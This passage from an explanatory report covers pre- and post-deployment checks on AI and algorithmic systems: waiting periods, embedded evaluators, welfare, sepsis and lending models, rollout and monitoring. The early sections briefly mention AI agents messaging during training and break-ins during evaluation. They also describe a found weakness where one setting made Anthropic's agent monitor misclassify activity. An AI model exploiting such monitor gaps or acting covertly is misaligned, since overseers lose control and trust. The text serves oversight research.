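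A single check before internal use can also be too late, since OpenAI's agents were already exchanging messages during training. UK AISI has proposed testing at intervals throughout a model's life, including whenever a model in training beats the previous best on general benchmarks. Daws (2026) reports in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* that the institute published technical guidance in October 2026 on gaps that appear during training and evaluation. This focus fits the summer's incidents, which all began before the final check that a release rule would require.

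Most legal duties currently apply at release, but California's SB 53 also requires developers of frontier models to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Nobody has to check or approve the model. Charnock and colleagues note that developers must send these summaries every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

Anthropic's chief executive goes further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which proposes five elements for a US law: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and measures to pace development more broadly. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. The government could block training, internal use or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

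This would add an outside decision-maker to the check before internal use. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, supports the power to block but expects disputes over its use because the science of risk assessment is immature. Lifland still prefers those disputes to trusting companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits.

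### Waiting periods

A waiting period is simpler to enforce than a specification. It bars the developer from using a new model for certain purposes until a fixed time has passed. Amodei proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model is used to help build the next one. The wait would apply only to models with significantly greater capabilities, and a qualified agency could extend it substantially. The aim is to prevent full *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI models build their successors, which build theirs, without human involvement or understanding.

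Anthropic has adopted a shorter version as an experiment, as Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) confirms. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research on making later models more capable. It has also delayed its next large pre-training run by at least six weeks, although its other research continues.

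Training and testing alternate, so "after training" has no obvious date. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) sets out the main choices this wording leaves open: how long to wait, what to block, and which checkpoint the waiting period starts from.

Suppose a developer saves a useful checkpoint on day 0, finishes the model on day 50 and releases it on day 140. With a 60-day wait, the choice of starting point has a large effect:

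| When the clock starts | Early checkpoint available | Final version available |
|---|---|---|
| At the first checkpoint | Day 60 | Day 60 |
| Separately for each checkpoint | Day 60 | Day 110 |
| At the final version | Day 110 | Day 110 |
| At public release | Day 200 | Day 200 |

If the waiting period starts at the first checkpoint, testers get only 10 days with the finished model. annawang prefers a separate waiting period for each checkpoint. The developer would send an auditor a *hash*, a short fingerprint calculated from the exact weights, so the auditor could later confirm which version the company was using without having a copy of it. The waiting period would initially last about 10 days and might rise to 90, and an auditor could grant an exception for a specific emergency.

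The last row of the table reflects Patel's proposal to count only from public release. AdamYedidia (2026) summarizes the reasoning in *Dwarkesh on public model release*: a company that isn't confident it can prevent the public from misusing a model should certainly not use that model to build a more powerful one. The rule would also end long periods of secret use. But it would give companies a reason to release a model sooner than its safeguards justify, and some releases are irreversible. It would also bar a company from ever using a model not meant for release, like the one in the Hugging Face incident, to improve its successors.

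Someone also has to decide which models are capable enough to be covered. If the rule applies to models at least 10% better than the previous one, a developer could advance by 3% at a time and never wait. annawang closes this loophole by comparing each checkpoint with the last model that completed its wait. The fourth 3% step would then trigger a new wait, because it brings the total gain to nearly 13%.

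Amodei's version of the rule blocks only research that improves future models, so a company could use a new model for other work from the first day. annawang's version blocks all internal use except safety testing, though it does not count further training of the same checkpoint as use. Neither version would have prevented the break-ins at OpenAI or Anthropic, because they happened during evaluation, which both versions allow.

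Waiting periods are meant to address a different danger, the speed of automated AI research, and may slow it only modestly. Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delay is short because researchers would keep using the best model already available, which would be only slightly worse than the new one.

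Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and that a 14-day wait would delay it by two weeks. The delay to Anthropic's pre-training run would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Lifland and the other pair of authors used versions of the same forecasting model, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent models would be. Lifland also stresses that the uncertainty is large. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day commitment hopelessly inadequate.

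Two weeks could still be useful for testing. In the example from an earlier section, ten testers could read about 1,600 records of long tasks in that time. But a waiting period ends on a fixed date whatever the testers find. For it to work as a safeguard, the developer also needs a conformity check at the end that can keep the model out of use.

### Evaluators inside the company

The third remedy is to let outsiders watch development as it happens. *Embedded evaluators* are employed by an independent organization, but they usually work in the developer's offices and have roughly the same access as its safety staff. They can inspect monitoring software, read internal documents and question engineers. Nuclear power, banking and meat production already have on-site inspections.

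METR carried out the first such assessment at an AI company in March 2026. Charnock and colleagues report that one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents. The employee found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic had not known about. For example, changing a single setting could make the system misclassify an agent's activity and become much less likely to monitor it. METR considered this flaw very hard to spot without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, so an outsider testing the model over the internet would probably have missed it.

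The pilot was small and covered only part of one safeguard. The investigation at OpenAI was larger but also limited. The three investigators could not query the model that drove the attack or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They worked on site for six days and had about 1,300 transcripts, all extremely long. Even at an optimistic half hour per transcript, three people working eight-hour days could have read only about 290 in that time. The investigators gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable.

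Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. Evaluators would examine how the company monitors its agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models are aligned. They would take serious unresolved concerns to the board or another oversight body, and eventually to the government.

This arrangement might have helped at OpenAI. An evaluator with access to both the training team and the security team could have connected the messages seen in May with the outage in July, though it's impossible to know whether one would have. An evaluator could also have seen the warning signs and failed to persuade anyone to act, since embedded evaluators normally produce findings and cannot block a model.

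It is hard for evaluators to stay independent when their access depends on the company's goodwill. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks that evaluators keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with the developer and accept no payment that depends on their findings. METR took no payment for the OpenAI investigation, but it accepted about $400,000 in computing credits to run its analysis. METR stands by its conclusions, but acknowledged that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some drafting and redaction decisions.

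OpenAI began a wider program with four outside organizations on November 16, 2026. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at tasks.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of organizations but argues that the access falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. For instance, Apollo cannot publish information based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may report that OpenAI refused to confirm something, so readers can at least know that evidence is missing, which they can't learn from most system cards.

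Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such programs may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. Ensuring that influence is probably the hardest part, because a developer can give evaluators full access and still release the model despite what they find.

### Delay, leaks and companies that stay out

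All three remedies take time. A 24-hour review is short compared with weeks or months of training, but a company could lose its lead during a 90-day wait. Embedded evaluators take up engineers' and lawyers' time, and the few qualified organizations may have to neglect other testing. But accidents also cause delays. Charnock and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement that the Hugging Face incident "temporarily slowed model development" and brought great cost and delays to its research.

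Companies also worry that an embedded evaluator may overhear plans unrelated to the assessment or learn techniques that a competitor would value. Banks and nuclear plants manage similar risks with escorts, company-owned devices and limits on what inspectors can take away. Some senior US bank examiners must wait a year before working for a bank they have supervised. If AI evaluators faced comparable limits, they might pose less risk than ordinary employees, who may be free to move straight to a rival. On-site inspections can also be safer than remote testing, which may require a company to send sensitive credentials over the internet.

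Legal exposure is harder to remove. An evaluator's notes can become evidence in a lawsuit, as happened when a US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. Charnock and colleagues think developers mostly have to accept this risk, because an assessment that could never produce bad news would provide no assurance. They allow for redactions, and even for exit clauses that let a developer withdraw before publication. Such a clause would be a serious weakness, because if companies could cancel unfavorable reports, the published ones would make the industry look better than it is.

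Voluntary schemes also put the companies that join at a disadvantage, because they risk embarrassment and lawsuits over problems that other developers can keep private. New York employers had much the same reason to hide bad audits. A law requiring every large developer to admit evaluators would remove this disadvantage within one country. Illinois's SB 315 moves toward this by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, but the audit concerns compliance with the law's own requirements and need not involve anyone observing the models in use.

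Such a law would not cover foreign developers. Amodei opposes a general pause partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But according to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he thinks the United States is far enough ahead of China to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to slow China down. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead, and would therefore require an international agreement.

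The disagreement matters much more for long waiting periods than for quicker safeguards. A company with a lead of a few months has time to check whether a test environment is connected to the internet, review a model for a day before staff use it, and have someone outside the company read the monitoring records.

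## Checking after release

The last of the six premises, that the system stays the same after the check, can become false in three ways. The people or cases the system handles may differ from those in the test, which is called distribution shift. The developer may update the system. Users, or the people the system judges, may also respond to it in ways that change how well it works.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

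When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker looks for irregularities and sends suspicious applications to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon the applicant and visit their home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model that would take over the caseworker's screening, send fewer people to investigators and find more real errors.

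Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the model through a public records request and designed tests that the city ran on its applicants' data. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), from the same investigation, adds interviews with the people involved.

The model learned from 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 facts about each applicant, such as total assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. Any applicant with a risk score above 0.56 went to the investigators.

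The city also had to decide what "fair" meant. Lighthouse Reports calculated four measures for the first version of the model, and they do not agree about which group it treated worse:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
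| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city chose the second measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It ran the first version of the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts re-examined the ones the model flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants 30% more often than Dutch ones, people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women. The caseworkers, by contrast, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

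To correct the model, the data scientists changed the weight of each training example. Among past applicants who had deserved an investigation, they gave more weight to those with a Western nationality and less to the others. Among applicants who had not deserved one, they did the reverse. The difference between nationalities nearly disappeared, and internal tests suggested that the model was also more accurate than the caseworkers.

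Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that the correction could not guarantee fairness for narrower groups, such as women with a migration background. A council of benefit recipients and their advocates had already asked the city to drop the project.

The city tested the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications in a pilot that Lighthouse Reports dates to June through August 2023. This time the model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than other applicants. It also flagged more people for investigation than the caseworkers had, and was no better at identifying the applications that warranted it.

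The two accounts differ on whether caseworkers still screened applications alongside the model. Pulitzer Center describes a caseworker reviewing the same applications in parallel, while Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the model's results with theirs.

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project, which had cost an estimated €535,000. The project's manager had wanted about another year to refine the model. The city went back to relying on its caseworkers, whose own mistakes disproportionately affected women and Dutch nationals, so stopping the model did not remove that bias.

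Nobody has established that Amsterdam's applicants had changed. Lighthouse Reports suspects that the 0.56 threshold was too low, because more than half of the training examples deserved an investigation while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of applicants. That would explain the extra investigations but not the reversal of the bias. The bias may have reversed because the correction fit the older applications too closely.

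Chance may also have played a part. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, a rate 22% higher for women. If the true rates were equal, a gap at least this large would still appear about 16% of the time. If the pilot had instead found rates of 20% and 24.4%, which is also a 22% difference, a gap that large would appear only about 3% of the time under the same assumption. A pilot of this size can therefore raise serious doubt about a model, but it is often too small to establish whether the problem is real.

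### When fairness does not travel

*Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (Schrouff, Harris and colleagues, 2022) gives better evidence that a change of patients was responsible. The researchers trained a model to recognize skin conditions from photographs, using 12,024 cases from 17 sites in two US states. They counted an answer as correct if the right condition was among the model's top three guesses. The largest difference in accuracy between age groups was 1.05 percentage points on new cases from the same US service and 12.86 points on 1,843 cases from Colombia.

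Schrouff and colleagues looked for the reason by comparing one part of the data at a time. The Colombian patients were older, with a median age of 44, compared with 40 for the US patients. When the researchers weighted the data so that both countries had the same mix of ages and sexes, some conditions were still more common in one country. They then compared patients of the same age and sex with the same condition, and the images still differed. For one common diagnosis among older women, a typical US case had three images and a typical Colombian case had five.

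Dividing up a shift this way helps predict whether it will change the error gap between groups. Let A be a person's group, Y the true outcome and X the information the model receives. The gap is certain to stay the same if P(X | A, Y) does, meaning that among people with the same group and true outcome, X is distributed as it was before the shift.

The number of women applying to a lender could therefore double without changing the gap between men's and women's rates of wrongful refusal, as long as the creditworthy women resembled last year's. But if more of the creditworthy women have career breaks, and the model penalizes career breaks, the gap will grow even if the numbers of men and women stay the same. A monitor that only counts applicants from each group would miss this.

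The gap between groups can also stay the same size while the groups a model does badly for change. Schrouff and colleagues trained a second model to predict long stays in general intensive care units and tested it in units for heart patients. The largest gap between age groups was about 7 points in both types of unit, but the model did relatively badly for patients aged 45 to 64 in the general units and relatively well for them in the heart units.

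### A sepsis model in use

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that can damage the organs. The Epic Sepsis Model, sold by Epic, a large supplier of hospital software, scores each patient's risk every 15 minutes, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. The model raised an alert in 18% of the stays but missed 67% of the patients who had sepsis. Its AUROC, where guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1, was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

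The main cause of the Epic sepsis model's failure seems to have been its definition of success, although writers often cite it as a model that worked in one place and failed in another. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated it from when a clinician intervened. A model built this way can score well by recognizing patients whom doctors already suspect of having sepsis. The fault existed before any hospital installed the model, so a local test against a better definition could have found it before the model issued any alerts.

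The pandemic changed the mix of patients in hospitals. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared alerts in the third week before each health system's first COVID-19 case with alerts in the third week after it. The share of patients who triggered an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. The hospitals had 35% fewer patients, yet staff received 43% more alerts. The University of Michigan switched the alerts off after nurses complained. The researchers did not measure the alerts' accuracy, and some of the extra alerts may have been correct, because hospitals had canceled elective surgery and the remaining patients were sicker.

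Epic released a new version in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it in 227,091 hospital visits across four US health systems. Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, and it performed better than the old version in all four systems. The researchers found no major difference in performance by age, sex, race or ethnicity beyond what the groups' different rates of sepsis would predict, which is a more encouraging result than the one for skin conditions.

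The alert threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases still varied widely. It was 14 at one health system and 37 at another. A hospital that needed the lower threshold but copied the higher one could miss many of the patients it meant to catch. Each of the four health systems had also fine-tuned the model on its own past patients, so they were using slightly different models, and if one passed a check, the others would still need their own.

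### Updates and reactions

A model's users may change even if its developer leaves the model alone. According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023. A test of the software would not show whether staff read the alerts, but patients benefit only if somebody does.

Reactions to a model's alerts can also make the model look better than it is. The 2026 sepsis study counted a patient as having sepsis only if a clinician had ordered both a laboratory culture and antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to order both for a borderline patient, the patient is more likely to be counted as having sepsis, which would make the alert count as correct. The researchers acknowledge this risk but think the effect was small, because the hospitals recorded sepsis about as often as before and had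 already been using alerts from the old version.

Updates are a simpler problem because the developer knows when it makes one, but they can be very frequent. Uber's *Raising the Bar on ML Model Deployment Safety* reports that the company runs thousands of models and retrains many of them daily or weekly. No committee could review every version, so Uber has automated much of its checking.

### Shadow runs, small releases and rollback

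Uber's platform handles more than 15 million predictions per second at its busiest. A faulty model can affect a great many people within minutes, and the company uses a sequence of safeguards that limits how many:

1. **Shadow running.** The new model receives the same live inputs as the current one, but only the current model's output reaches users. Software records both outputs and compares them. In 2025, more than 75% of Uber's critical online uses included this step.
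2. **Release to a small share of users.** The new model takes over a thin slice of the traffic while software watches how it performs.
3. **Automatic rollback.** If the error rate, response time or use of computing power crosses a set limit, the software restores the last version that worked.
4. **Continuous monitoring.** Software compares live inputs and predictions with records from training, and sends an alert or blocks further releases if they differ too much.

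The fourth step can find faults that have little to do with the model. Suppose income was missing from 2% of a lender's training examples and is missing from 9% of today's applications. A supplier has probably changed a data format, and more of the model's predictions are now guesses made without income data. Uber traces many of its severe incidents to such changes in incoming data. It reports that it now detects drops in performance within hours, when they once went unnoticed for days.

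Shadow running carries almost no risk because nobody acts on the new model's output, but this also limits what it can reveal. A hospital cannot learn whether doctors would ignore the new model's alerts, because the doctors never receive them. If a lender's new model would approve 60 people whom the old one refuses, the lender cannot learn whether those 60 would repay, because they never get the loans.

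A small release exposes only a small share of users to the new model. Suppose a chatbot has 100,000 users a day and a new version harms one in 1,000. A full release would harm about 100 people a day, and a release to 1% of users about one. By the rule of three, the developer needs about 3,000 users, or three days at 1%, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

This works much less well for a lender. Suppose 1,000 creditworthy people from each group apply every month and the lender uses the new model for 10% of them. The lender would need 23 months to reach the 2,300 per group that the earlier example required for a pass, even if it could tell at once who was creditworthy. A small release suits systems with many users and obvious failures, so a small lender has to rely more on a thorough test on past applicants.

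Uber's rollback limits, as the company describes them, also concern technical failures. A model that responds promptly and never crashes would stay within them even if it treated one group badly. Uber lists bias detection among its plans for larger models. Rollback also does not help with models whose weights are openly released.

Amsterdam's pilot had the main elements of a small release: a limited number of applicants, measurements by group, and an official with the power to stop it. But it had no preset limit that would stop the model automatically. The city announced its decision about three months after the pilot's last application.

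### Approving updates in advance

Regulated products raise a further difficulty. If every improvement to a medical device needs a new review, manufacturers may leave a mediocre model in place, but if no update needs one, the original review soon means little. The US Food and Drug Administration's answer is the predetermined change control plan, in which a manufacturer describes future updates when it first applies to sell a device. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) asks for three parts:

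- a description of the planned changes;
- the method for developing, testing and introducing each one;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, singly and together.

If the agency approves the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. The method has to specify in advance what results an updated model must achieve, and keep the test data separate. The manufacturer therefore checks each update for conformity under rules the regulator has already accepted.

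In a January 2025 webinar, FDA staff gave the example of an imaging system that uses a drug to highlight possible cancers. The plan allows the manufacturer to make the system faster as long as its accuracy in finding cancers and ruling out healthy tissue doesn't fall below a preset level. If the manufacturer retrains the model, makes it 20% faster and shows that its accuracy is statistically equivalent to before, it can release the update immediately. To use the system with a different dose of the drug, the manufacturer has to apply again, because the plan doesn't cover doses.

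*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how developers updated Fibresolve, a system that helps diagnose a lung disease, under such a plan. The new version had to meet the same targets as the original when tested on patients whose data was not used in training, and the developers compared its results for subgroups with the previous version's.

Keeping the original targets helps guard against gradual decline. If each update were allowed to be up to 1 point worse than the last, ten updates could make a device 10 points worse without breaking the rule.

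RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* reports that most makers of AI devices so far do not have one of these plans. The plans are optional, and a manufacturer has to know early on what it will want to change.

The EU AI Act similarly requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, unless the provider defined the change during the first assessment. But *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed that definition must be. A provider could try to write one vague enough to cover almost any change.

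Neither rule helps much when the model stays the same but the patients change. *AEGIS*, a proposal for supervising medical AI after approval, explains that the FDA's database of adverse events cannot capture gradual declines in performance, because they are not events that anyone has to report.

### Missing outcomes and missing groups

All monitoring after release has the weakness that someone must encounter a fault before anyone can detect it. Detection is slow when outcomes are late or missing, and the earlier cost calculation showed that slow detection makes a release check more valuable.

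A lender learns which approved applicants repay, but it can't tell which of the applicants it refused would have repaid. It can therefore monitor defaults, but its fairness specification is about wrongful refusals, which it can't identify.

One remedy is to approve a few of the refused applicants at random. Suppose the model refuses 1,000 people, the lender gives loans to 50 of them anyway, and 15 repay. Then about 30% of the refusals were probably mistakes, although with only 50 loans the true figure could easily be 20% or 40%. The other 35 loans lose the lender money and harm the people who could not afford them.

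Data on group membership may also be missing. A lender cannot compare error rates by ethnicity if it does not record ethnicity, and it may have legal reasons not to record it. Even with good data, monitoring finds only the differences that someone looks for. Lighthouse Reports discovered that Smart Check was more likely to wrongly flag applicants with children. The city had never tested for this difference, and the correction for nationality had made it worse.

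### Repeated tests and false alarms

Someone who tests often enough will eventually find a problem that isn't there. Suppose a lender tests its model every month, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm when the model is just within its limits. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is

1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%.

With 50 groups to test each month, the lender would run 600 tests a year and could expect up to 30 false alarms. Its staff would soon start ignoring the alarms, as hospital staff often do with sepsis alerts.

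The lender can divide the 5% among the 12 tests, as it did for repeated attempts at a release check. Each test then has a 0.42% chance of a false alarm, but the monitor misses more real problems. Suppose the lender makes 1,000 loans a month, and its specification allows at most 10% of new borrowers to be late with their first payment. Without the correction, a test raises the alarm when more than about 11.6% are late. With it, the threshold is about 12.5%. If the true rate rises to 12%, the correction lowers the chance of detecting the rise in any given month from 67% to 31%.

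The number of examples needed per group grows much more slowly than the number of groups. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many examples it takes to certify that a model is right at least 90% of the time when its true error rate is 5%. For an 80% chance of success, one group needs 179 examples, and 50 groups need 450 each. The number rises far more when the true error rate is close to the 10% limit. At 9%, each of the 50 groups needs 13,407 examples.

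Statisticians have also designed *sequential tests*, which allow any number of looks. To use one, the lender could start with a score of 1. Whenever a borrower is late with the first payment, it multiplies the score by 0.15/0.10 = 1.5, because a late payment is 1.5 times as likely if the true rate is 15% as if it is 10%. Whenever a borrower pays on time, it multiplies the score by 0.85/0.90 ≈ 0.94. It raises the alarm if the score ever reaches 20.

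If the true rate is 10%, each new borrower leaves the score unchanged on average, since 0.10 × 1.5 + 0.90 × (0.85/0.90) = 1. The chance of the score *ever* reaching 20 is therefore at most 1/20, or 5%, by Ville's inequality. This limit holds even if the lender checks the score after every payment indefinitely. If the true rate is 15%, the score reaches 20 after about 250 loans on average, or roughly a week's lending.

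The lender has to decide in advance how large a rise it wants to detect. If the true rate is 12%, the score tends to shrink and may never reach 20. A version built to detect 12%, with multipliers of 1.2 and about 0.98, would reach 20 after about 1,400 loans.

A model that starts well and deteriorates later is harder to catch. After 1,000 loans at a 10% rate, the score in the first version will typically have fallen to about 0.00002, so it must rise much further to reach the alarm level once the model deteriorates. The usual solution is to reset the score to 1 whenever it falls below 1. This gives up the lifetime guarantee, and false alarms will eventually occur, but the lender can make them rare. With an alarm level of 10,000 instead of 20, false alarms will be at least 10,000 loans apart on average, and a rise to 15% still takes only about 750 loans to detect.

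### When a pass expires

An evaluation that a system passes should state what would make the result lapse. A new version is the obvious case, but Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that an outside evaluator's finding should also lapse when the setting or the use changes. Uber already accounts for evaluations going out of date by including in its model safety score the share of models its teams have evaluated in the past 30 days.

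A lender could write its rules for a new check like this:

| What has changed | What to test again |
|---|---|
| The model, including by retraining or compression | Everything |
| The score an applicant needs for approval | Approval rates and error gaps |
| The applicants, for instance after the lender expands to another state | Accuracy and error gaps among the new applicants |
| The source of an input, such as a new credit bureau | Accuracy and error gaps |
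| Nothing that anyone has noticed, but a year has passed | Everything, on recent applicants |

The last row is there because monitoring can fail too. The check in that row resembles a traditional audit, in which an outsider examines the system at fixed intervals. Such audits can go much deeper than a monitor, but their results may be out of date by the time they are available.

The review of Upstart's lending model had this problem, because the company updated the model before the review ended. Black and colleagues explain that measuring the difference between Black and white applicants was not enough. Under US discrimination law, the investigators also had to look for an alternative model that would reduce the difference and still predict well enough. If a lender updates its model every three months and a review takes six, the lender will have updated the model twice by the time the review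 ends.

Continuous testing would have measured the difference in approval rates for each new version as soon as it was built. It would not have found the alternative model or settled whether that model predicted well enough, a question the law leaves unclear. The investigators' search might have stayed useful if Upstart had been required to repeat it with the same software for every later version.

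Illinois's SB 315 will require annual audits of the largest AI developers from 2028, focused on catastrophic risks. A bill in the US Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act, would require an assessment every six months. Both intervals are long compared with how often developers update their models. OpenAI was updating GPT-4o about once every ten weeks. At that rate, an annual audit of one version would describe the model in use for at most about ten weeks of the year.

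An annual audit makes more sense if it examines the company's procedures, because these change more slowly than its models. The auditor could pick several versions from the past year and ask for the test results, the limits that applied and the name of whoever approved each release. It could also feed a deliberately faulty model into the monitoring system and measure how long the system takes to raise an alarm.
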